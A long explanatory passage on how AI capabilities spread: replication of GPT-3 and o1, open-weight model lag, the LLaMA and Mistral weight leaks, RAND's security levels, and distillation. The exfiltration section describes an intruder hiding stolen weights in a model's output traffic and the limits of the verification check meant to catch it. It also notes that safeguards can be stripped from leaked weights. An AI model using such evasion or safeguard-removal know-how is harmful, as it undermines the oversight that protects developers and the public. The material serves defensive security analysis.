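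Chips were the main obstacle for most would-be replicators, even though Meta's could do the work up to six times as efficiently as OpenAI's and other groups had published useful software and advice by 2022. Cottier estimates that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project of this kind. Expertise was the next biggest obstacle. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, since data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public.

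EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy co-founded in 2020, tried to make an open copy of GPT-3 using donated chips. By early 2022 it had built a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, every publicly known model in GPT-3's class came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million or from a partnership with one. Lack of money was the main reason students could not replicate GPT-3 during those two years.

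Money could also replace some of the skill, because tacit knowledge in this case mainly reduced the number of expensive mistakes. Cottier estimates that a developer with about $2 million for computing would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, because almost everything would have had to work the first time. With about $10 million, the developer could have afforded failed runs, and four people with two years' experience of large training runs between them would have been enough.

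DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the data and the engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked the conviction that such a model would be so useful and that making models bigger would improve them so predictably. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped up other developers most. Had OpenAI not published the GPT-3 paper and the research on scaling behind it, he thinks another developer would have taken about six months to make the discovery, with a range of one to 18 months. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that a developer can gain time by keeping quiet about a result as well as by withholding the weights, though a company that wants customers for its model can't keep quiet for long.

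### What Meta's engineers wrote down

Along with OPT-175B, Meta published the logbook its engineers kept during training, which runs to more than 100 pages. It records in unusual detail the practical skills that papers on large models tend to leave out.

The final run used 992 chips for about two months and finished in January 2022. Machines kept breaking down, and Meta reported restarting the run by hand at least 35 times and replacing more than 100 machines. A harder problem was that the model's error, which should fall steadily, sometimes shot up and stayed high. The engineers then went back to a copy saved before the trouble, reduced the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights at each step) and tried again.

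Nobody could tell the team how far back to restart training or how much to reduce the learning rate. They noticed that the error tended to rise sharply when certain values inside the model did, so they chose restart points where those values looked healthy. At one stage they switched to a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back. The paper's graph of the learning rate has many abrupt steps where the team decided to change it, instead of the smooth curve a textbook would show.

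The bomb designers described this kind of judgement to MacKenzie and Spinardi, but here the people exercising it recorded what they did, including their mistakes. Their logbook gives readers a series of worked cases rather than a rule. Nobody has measured how much time it saved later teams, and reading about someone else's failed runs is probably a poor substitute for having had your own. Cottier's requirement of two years' experience came after the logbook was published.

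Some of the skill soon became unnecessary anyway. BigScience, an international research collaboration that also kept a public log, had seen a trial model with 104 billion weights break down in much the same way. It trained its full model, BLOOM, released in July 2022, on newer chips that supported a number format with a wider range of values, and training went far more smoothly.

### o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning, which makes it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. It also published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI withheld the weights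 and the details of the training method. It also hid the full reasoning, the most instructive part of the output, and showed users only a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own preview running by 20 November, ten weeks later, and reported that the preview matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. On 20 January 2025 it released the weights of the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, with a paper explaining how the company had made it. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and the full version of o1 scored 79.2.

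DeepSeek's method was simpler than many outsiders had expected. The company started with V3, a conventional language model released in December, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model produced a group of answers to each problem, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. In a first experiment, without any worked examples, this raised the model's score on the AIME from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples. After a round of reinforcement learning, it retrained the original V3 on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by the model from that round and filtered for quality, and then ran another round of reinforcement learning.

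The paper also has a section on two methods that DeepSeek had tried without success: a second model that graded each step of the reasoning, and a search through possible solutions like the one chess and Go programs use. Many researchers had guessed that o1 worked in one of these ways, so the section could save them months of work.

Other companies published similar methods. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described its Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1 and had also avoided step-by-step grading and tree search. Alibaba's much smaller QwQ-32B followed in March 2025, trained with rewards for correct mathematical answers and for code that passed its tests. In June, the French company Mistral released Magistral and reported that its larger version had learned to reason without any examples from existing reasoning models. That is useful evidence of independent replication, because OpenAI had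 alleged that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Moonshot's timing also suggests that a capable team could find the method once it knew that reinforcement learning worked.

Figures published two years later help explain the speed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, compares several generations of models. One measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the comparison, o1 had almost exactly the same loss as OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Yet on Anthropic's index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Nearly all the improvement came from the later stage of training, so a developer that already had a good conventional model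 could catch up without building a bigger one.

That stage was also cheap. DeepSeek later reported spending $294,000 on computing for R1, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of V3. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or chip purchases.

R1's paper still left out part of what DeepSeek did in practice. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published algorithm to a smaller model on which DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on the AIME, but their first attempt reached only 30. After diagnosing the problems, they made four changes and reached 50 with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They published the whole system, called DAPO, in March 2025. An experienced team had needed about two months to rediscover what the paper left out or find something as good. The British laser builders who could not see why their copy failed gave up,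 but a team working on a model can change one setting, run the test again and compare the scores.

| Withheld model | Announced | First known match | First comparable weights released to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | By August 2019 | August 2019, after 6 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | December 2020 | May 2022, after 23 months, to researchers on request |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | November 2024 | January 2025, after 4 months |

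Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the capabilities differ too much for the intervals to be strictly comparable. GPT-3 stands out because it alone required far more chips than the groups trying to replicate it were used to paying for. Students could replicate GPT-2 with free computing credits, and o1 was mainly an advance in method.

### Staff and secrets

Collins found that the laser spread through visits and exchanges of staff. AI companies have had many of both. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, lists among them Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Securing OpenAI's weights could not have stopped these people from knowing how to train a model like GPT-3.

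The replicators in the table succeeded without hiring the original team. Gokaslan and Cohen worked from a paper. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek's team had learned from a large published literature and from its own earlier models, and it trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Hiring people from the original lab can shorten the work, but by 2024 a strong team evidently did not need to.

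Leading companies have since become more careful about what they publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

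### Better algorithms, fewer chips

Kaplan says that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That limit is about 300 times what GPT-3 took, but outsiders had supposed that the Claude models took more. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

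Efficient private training methods help containment only while they stay secret. What a training run achieves depends roughly on the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that a leading company's private methods make each operation count for four times as much as the best public ones do (an invented figure). If the leader uses 10^26 operations, a rival with only public methods needs 4 × 10^26 to match it. The rival must therefore find four times as many chips, which makes the secret worth guarding. But if it learns the methods, it needs only a quarter of the chips it needed before. McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes that his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, more of Anthropic's lead consists of knowledge that an employee could memorize and take elsewhere.

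Public methods also improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of roughly three to four each year. At a factor of three, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Kembery (2024) warned of this in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, when most proposals for controlling AI focused on very large training runs.

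The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring chips. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. If one of those took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. These are guesses, but they are a good reason not to read too much into the announcement. How much protection monitoring chips still offers depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

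Chips also matter because some improvements work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a tenth in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A group with few chips would gain little from stealing it. Companies also need chips to test ideas for new improvements, and Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. In that model, a laboratory with the same staff as the leader but a tenth of the chips would advance at about 35 per cent of the leader's pace. But that handicap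 applies to making discoveries, and DeepSeek's readers did not have to repeat the experiments that had failed.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The three OpenAI cases each concern one model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the most recent estimate of the general lag between closed and open-weight models. Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. This lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

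On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The length of the lag depends on which dates are compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. But Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, as Willison (2026) recorded that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Measured to that date, a second developer took 52 days to catch up.

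The measured lag also depends on the tests. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that some developers tune their models to the public questions, in which case Raschka's figure may make open-weight models look better than they are. A general index is also a poor measure of any single dangerous skill, and the lag in cyberattack has been longer.

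Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. In September 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on the company's own index, above the 179.4 scored by Fable 5.2, which was still its best public model in December. The lag is longer than 93 days when measured from the day a company first has a capability, and only the company knows how much longer.

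## The LLaMA leak and the security of weight files

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by about three months on general tests, because someone has to train each one. A person who obtains an existing weight file can skip the training. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a set of language models from Meta, leaked to the public about a week after Meta began taking requests for them.

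### From an application form to the public

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta announced it in February 2023 and described it as a way of "democratizing access" to AI research. CyberScoop reported that Meta would give the weights only to selected researchers, approved case by case. Boughedda wrote that government officials and members of civil society were also eligible. Successful applicants received the weight files rather than access to a service on Meta's machines, so Meta depended on every one of them to keep the files private.

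On 2 or 3 March (news reports differ by a day), someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the leak to one week after Meta started taking requests for access. The link used BitTorrent, which has downloaders share pieces of a file with each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*, a prankster then proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the LLaMA code, next to the application form, to "save bandwidth". gHacks' *Brace for impact* recorded that by 4 March one user had the smallest version running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, within the 24 gigabytes available on the best graphics cards for home computers.

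Meta did not deny the leak. It said it shared models with researchers to get their help evaluating and improving them. Later that month it sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice against a program that automated the download, but this did not remove the copies people already had.

About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that could run the smaller versions of LLaMA on a laptop. In the same month, Stanford researchers used the smallest version to build Alpaca, a model that follows instructions.

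The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Meta had hoped researchers would study bias, toxic language and misinformation, which are much less serious problems than help with weapons. The leak is therefore good evidence of how fast a file can spread, but not of how much harm a more dangerous model would do.

### The Mistral leak

The French company Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan, and users guessed from its behaviour that it came from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this in a statement reported by VentureBeat, saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had retrained Meta's openly released Llama 2 to make the model, so that the company could start working quickly with a few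 chosen customers.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had rounded the weights to make the file smaller. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a company recognise its own model and may help trace a leak, but can't undo one. The Decoder reported that in most of the first tests by users, even this smaller version equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model whose weights Mistral had published, and that in one test only GPT-4 did better.

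Mistral had given its model to far fewer people than Meta had, and the model still leaked. Neither case involved a break-in, as far as anyone has shown. Both companies had put weight files on machines they didn't control, and one recipient was enough to make them public. A company that offers a model only through its own servers avoids this risk, though its staff can still leak the files.

### What a thief gets

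The most thorough public study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American research organisation. It concentrates on the weights because so much of the cost of a model goes into producing them. Training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a model, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations into which the weights fit. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. It considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can remember it. A thief might also work it out from the weights.

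The thief can also remove the safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. In Collins's terms, the file is closer to a working laser than to instructions for building one. David Rose, the user who had LLaMA running by 4 March, for example, needed no skill in training models.

Hardware limits what a thief can do with a large model. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a three-terabyte file takes at least 38 chips. A well-funded criminal group could rent that many. Running a thousand copies in parallel would take 38,000, which is beyond almost everyone except large companies and states.

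The file also leaves out most of what the developer knows, including the training data, the code, the record of failed experiments and the judgement of the people who ran them. Somebody who stole GPT-3 in 2020 could have run it forever without learning how to make o1. A stolen model therefore goes out of date, unless the thief can use it to help build a successor.

In May 2026 Mistral had source code and training data stolen, rather than weights. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes how a group called TeamPCP took 450 collections of code and data and threatened to publish them unless someone bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. Code and data would help a competent rival train its own model, but the rival would still have to pay for the training and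 make the judgements that the code doesn't include.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways an attacker might get closer to the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. From this they derived five security levels (SLs), each with a list of protective measures.

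| Level | Attackers that the level is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, and capable groups for which the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
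| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

A company can reach SL1 largely by using modern commercial products and cloud services, and SL2 by applying the industry's best practices everywhere. SL3 requires it to distrust its own staff to some extent, so fewer people may access the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult. From there the cost rises steeply, because the company can no longer assume that any single defence will hold. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

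At SL5, the company would keep the weights on a network disconnected from the outside world, except when using them to serve customers. Even approved staff could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. Almost all hardware and software would have to come from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers, and engineers would sometimes have to leave a fault unrepaired because connecting their equipment would be too risky. The main difficulty is serving customers, since a commercial model must be online. RAND wanted someone to develop a specialised device that would let a model answer requests while keeping its weights locked inside.

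"Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," RAND's researchers wrote in 2024. They expected some of the work to take years and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Even SL5 would not guarantee protection, since they defined it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations.

Companies rarely disclose where they stand on this scale. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that Google described the security of its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2". SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, such as an employee with the motives of Mistral's over-enthusiastic customer, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

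### The public record since LLaMA

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral cases don't contradict this if theft means breaking in, since both companies had shared the files with others.

The best-known incidents of 2026 were not confirmed thefts of weights either. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to only about 40 companies to help them strengthen their defences. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its suppliers. The group could apparently use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, was not surprised, because thousands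 of people at the 40 companies probably had access.

There is also at least one open claim of theft. In *numbat*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, an anonymous user called burner22 offers what is supposedly the first of 772 pieces of an unfinished Anthropic model. As evidence, the user points out that the model's codename had appeared in an earlier leak of source code and that the numbers in the file are consistent with one another. This is weak evidence, because anyone can reuse a public codename and a forger could generate consistent numbers.

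The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring where states are concerned. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public. Such intruders usually go undetected for years, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The record is more informative about thieves who want publicity or money, because their thefts tend to come to light when they publish or try to sell what they took.

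AI Frontiers cites two related breaches as signs that internal models are vulnerable. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A foreign state would want internal models most, because waiting for the public release would put it months behind.

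### Work on better defences

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranks what the field should do next, based on the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents came second. Confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights even while a chip is using them, came fourth, and a tamper-proof device for holding weights came eighth.

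RAND recommended both technical measures in 2024, when its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step and thought it feasible in the near term. The field still lists confidential computing as something to implement and the device as something to design and build, which suggests that SL5 remains some way off. The two documents are not fully independent, since Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both. Lahav also co-founded Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the 2026 agenda discloses that Irregular could profit from several of its recommendations. But Irregular has no obvious commercial reason to put government deterrence first. Gekker and colleagues also argue that AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone.

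A data centre that serves a model sends out a great deal of text every day, and an intruder who controlled its machines might disguise parts of the weights as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit this. A language model chooses each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a program that can be rerun, so a separate, trusted machine can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have produced that answer. Small differences between chips make an exact match impossible, so the check allows some deviation and flags anything larger. An intruder who wanted to stay unnoticed would have to fit the stolen data into the deviations that the check allows.

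The delay this produces is easy to calculate. If the file has size S, the service sends out V of data a day, and an intruder can use a fraction f of that without detection, then

days needed = S / (V × f).

An intruder who could use all the outgoing traffic of a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day could steal a 1,000-gigabyte model in one day. In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, a method developed by Rinberg and colleagues reduced the usable share of traffic to less than 0.5 per cent, which would raise the time to more than 200 days. Ten times as much traffic would cut that to about 20 days. The method has not been tested on a frontier model, and it protects only against theft through this traffic. It also works only if the intruder does not control the machine that does the checking.

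Rinberg and colleagues point out that if a theft is slow enough, the model may no longer be worth having by the time the thief has all of it. The lag of open-weight models supports this. If anyone can download a model of similar general ability after about 93 days, a theft that takes 200 days gains nothing in general ability, though it may still be worthwhile for a skill in which open-weight models are further behind.

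### Can security hold off a determined state?

RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's own position is closer to the second view. In 2024, its researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

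The history of the atomic bomb also supports the pessimists' view, since Fuchs got a description of the bomb out of one of the most secret places in the United States. Khariton's team still needed years of work after that, whereas a state that stole a weight file and had enough chips could use the model almost at once.

RAND estimates that leading states can carry out standard operations more than 100 times a year, but even the strongest states can mount only a handful at the highest level. A company that reached SL4 would force a state to use one of those few operations to steal its weights. A state might well decide that a frontier model justified this, but it could no longer steal models routinely.

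There is no public evidence that spending on security would delay such an opponent by years. The 200 days that Rinberg and colleagues calculated apply to one route, and RAND stresses that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. If an employee could walk out with a copy in a week, a check that adds 199 days to another route is wasted.

Companies also have reasons to spend less on security than the public would want. AI Frontiers argues that SL5 would be too expensive for any single company, that isolated networks would slow research and put off talented staff, and that each company would rather leave shared problems, such as faults in common free software, for others to fix. This is a good case for government help, which could include threat intelligence and mock attacks by people who know how state attackers operate.

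The security levels below SL5 are worth paying for even if a determined state can get past them. A state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so fairly few people could misuse it, whereas the person who leaked LLaMA made it available to everybody. SL3 is designed to protect against insiders and criminals, who are more likely than an intelligence agency to publish a file or sell it to any buyer.

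## What a student model learns from a teacher's outputs

Even if a company keeps its weight file safe, someone can train another model on the answers its customers receive, a technique called distillation. Companies first used distillation to shrink their own models, and still do. Toner's example is Google, which distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. An outsider who distils another company's model sees much less of the teacher than Google sees of its own, and published experiments show fairly well how much that matters.

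### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method distillation. They wanted to replace large models, or groups of models whose predictions they averaged, with small ones that need less computation to serve many users. They treated a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which another model can learn with entirely different weights. They observed that people tend to identify the knowledge with the weights instead, which makes it hard to see how a model with a different structure could have the same knowledge.

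A model that classifies images gives each possible answer a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Hinton and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good model may very occasionally mistake for a garbage truck but almost never for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores for the three answers are 6, 2 and −2 (invented numbers):

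| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Teacher at T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The label gives only the right answer, while the teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of wrong answers are too small to affect training much, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both models while the student learned.

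The student produces its own probabilities, q, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = (1 − w) × T² × C(p, q at temperature T) + w × C(label, q at temperature 1),

where C(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ. This quantity, the cross-entropy, is smallest when q equals p. Hinton and colleagues got the best results with a small w, which makes the teacher count for more than the label. The factor T² is there because a higher temperature weakens the teacher's influence on the student's weights by about that much.

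Suppose one student agrees with the teacher exactly and another has the scores for garbage truck and carrot swapped. Both give BMW a probability of 0.982 at T = 1, so the label term is 0.018 for each. The first term, the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities at T = 4, is 0.832 for the student that agrees with the teacher and 0.987 for the other. Training with this term will therefore correct a mistake that doesn't change the label term.

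Hinton and colleagues used handwritten digits to test what a small student network could learn from a large teacher network's outputs. The teacher made 67 errors on the test images. The student made 146 when trained normally and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

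That result is a concern for containment because it means a student can pick up a skill from questions about something else. Every answer from the teacher contained information about 3s, however, because it included a probability for each of the ten digits. Customers of a commercial language model seldom get such informative answers.

### Learning from text alone

Most commercial services return text and hide the probabilities behind it. An outsider can still train a student in the ordinary way, by having it predict the teacher's written answer one word at a time. The loss is then

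loss = −Σₜ ln q(wordₜ | the question and the words before it).

Each word works like the bare label in the table. Asking the same question many times would reveal the probabilities, but only slowly, because the teacher in the example would answer "carrot" only about once in 3,000 attempts.

Losing the probabilities may matter less than the 2015 results suggest. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that matching a teacher's probabilities added 4.3 points on a difficult mathematics test for a student with 0.6 billion weights, but nothing for one with 4 billion. Text can also include the steps by which the teacher reached its answer, which a label lacks. According to Toner, one common use of distillation today is to have one model write training data for another.

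*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply a student model could learn to follow instructions from a teacher's outputs. The student was the smallest LLaMA model, which could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, wrote 52,000 examples of instructions and responses for less than $500. Training the student on them took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' responses without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

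Taori and colleagues were surprised, and cautioned that their evaluation was small. They also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher. For example, it said Tanzania's capital was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

### Style without ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such students had really caught up. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, mostly taken from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, and judged about 70 per cent of the best student's answers to be at least as good.

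On tests with definite answers, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. These tests covered factual questions, programming and general knowledge. The students had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13 per cent of the time, and the student 81 per cent. The students' confident, well-organised answers had impressed the raters, who missed the errors in them.

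Gudibande and colleagues also trained students on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of one test, Natural Questions. These are the percentages that each model got right on that test:

| Training data | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None from ChatGPT | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |
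| *ChatGPT itself* | *31* | *31* |

With the targeted data, the larger student closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may just come from practice at giving the short answers the test requires, and the chatty style of the broad data may have lowered the scores of the models trained on it. Even so, the result is less reassuring for containment than the paper's title suggests. Someone who wants one dangerous skill doesn't need to match the teacher at everything, and Gudibande and colleagues found narrow imitation far more feasible than broad imitation.

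The researchers argued that broad imitation failed because a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its original training, and a little extra training mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. Their broad dataset was about a thousandth the size of the original training data. Starting with a larger model helped much more than adding more answers from ChatGPT. Small students can still pick up a teacher's style without the substance. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to teach small models a teacher's habits of hedging and correcting itself. The students learned the phrases, but one student's score on a programming test fell from 36 to 28 per cent.

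### DeepSeek's comparison

By January 2025, developers had better starting models and a teacher that wrote out its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) directly compares distillation with independent training. DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, and another copy with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. On the 2024 AIME, the distilled copy scored 72.6 per cent and the other 47.0. The distilled copy also did better on the other three tests, by 2.7 points in mathematics, 7.1 in science and 17 in programming. Its AIME score was about seven points below R1's, although R1 is about 20 times as large.

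Flaws in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning don't fully explain the gap, since even the improved method from ByteDance and Tsinghua reached only 50 with the same starting model. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a model trained on just 920 solutions written by R1 beat that improved model and others like it, which had trained on tens of thousands of problems.

A student that improves so much from 920 examples must already have learned most of the mathematics, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' explanation. But distillation can also add abilities that the student lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models given many attempts at each problem. A student of R1 could solve problems that its starting model could not, whereas reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable at problems it could already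 solve sometimes.

Other comparisons favour distillation less. Mistral ran a similar one and found an average advantage of under two points, compared with 13 for DeepSeek, according to figures in *Scale or Reason?* (2025). In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every model they tried, and that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Their results probably differ from DeepSeek's because their students had less to learn from their teachers, which had at most 14 billion weights, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Someone distilling a withheld frontier capability would be closer to DeepSeek's position, with a teacher far ahead of the student.

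Learning from the reasoning in R1's answers is more like watching someone build a TEA laser than reading a manual for one. A student model sees hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, including false starts, and can pick up habits that nobody has put into words. Distillation can therefore pass on some tacit skill without personal contact, if the skill shows in the text.

A teacher can also pass on some of its skill as written instructions. In *Artifact Distillation* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out procedures for solving certain kinds of puzzle, and weaker models read them without further training. One open-weight model's overall score rose from 0.73 to 0.80. The procedures helped when they supplied a step the weaker model was missing.

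### Hidden reasoning and refusals

When a teacher model shows its reasoning on a hard problem, the student gets an example of every step to imitate, whereas a single number gives it almost nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that companies typically obscure their models' full reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which suggests that rivals want it.

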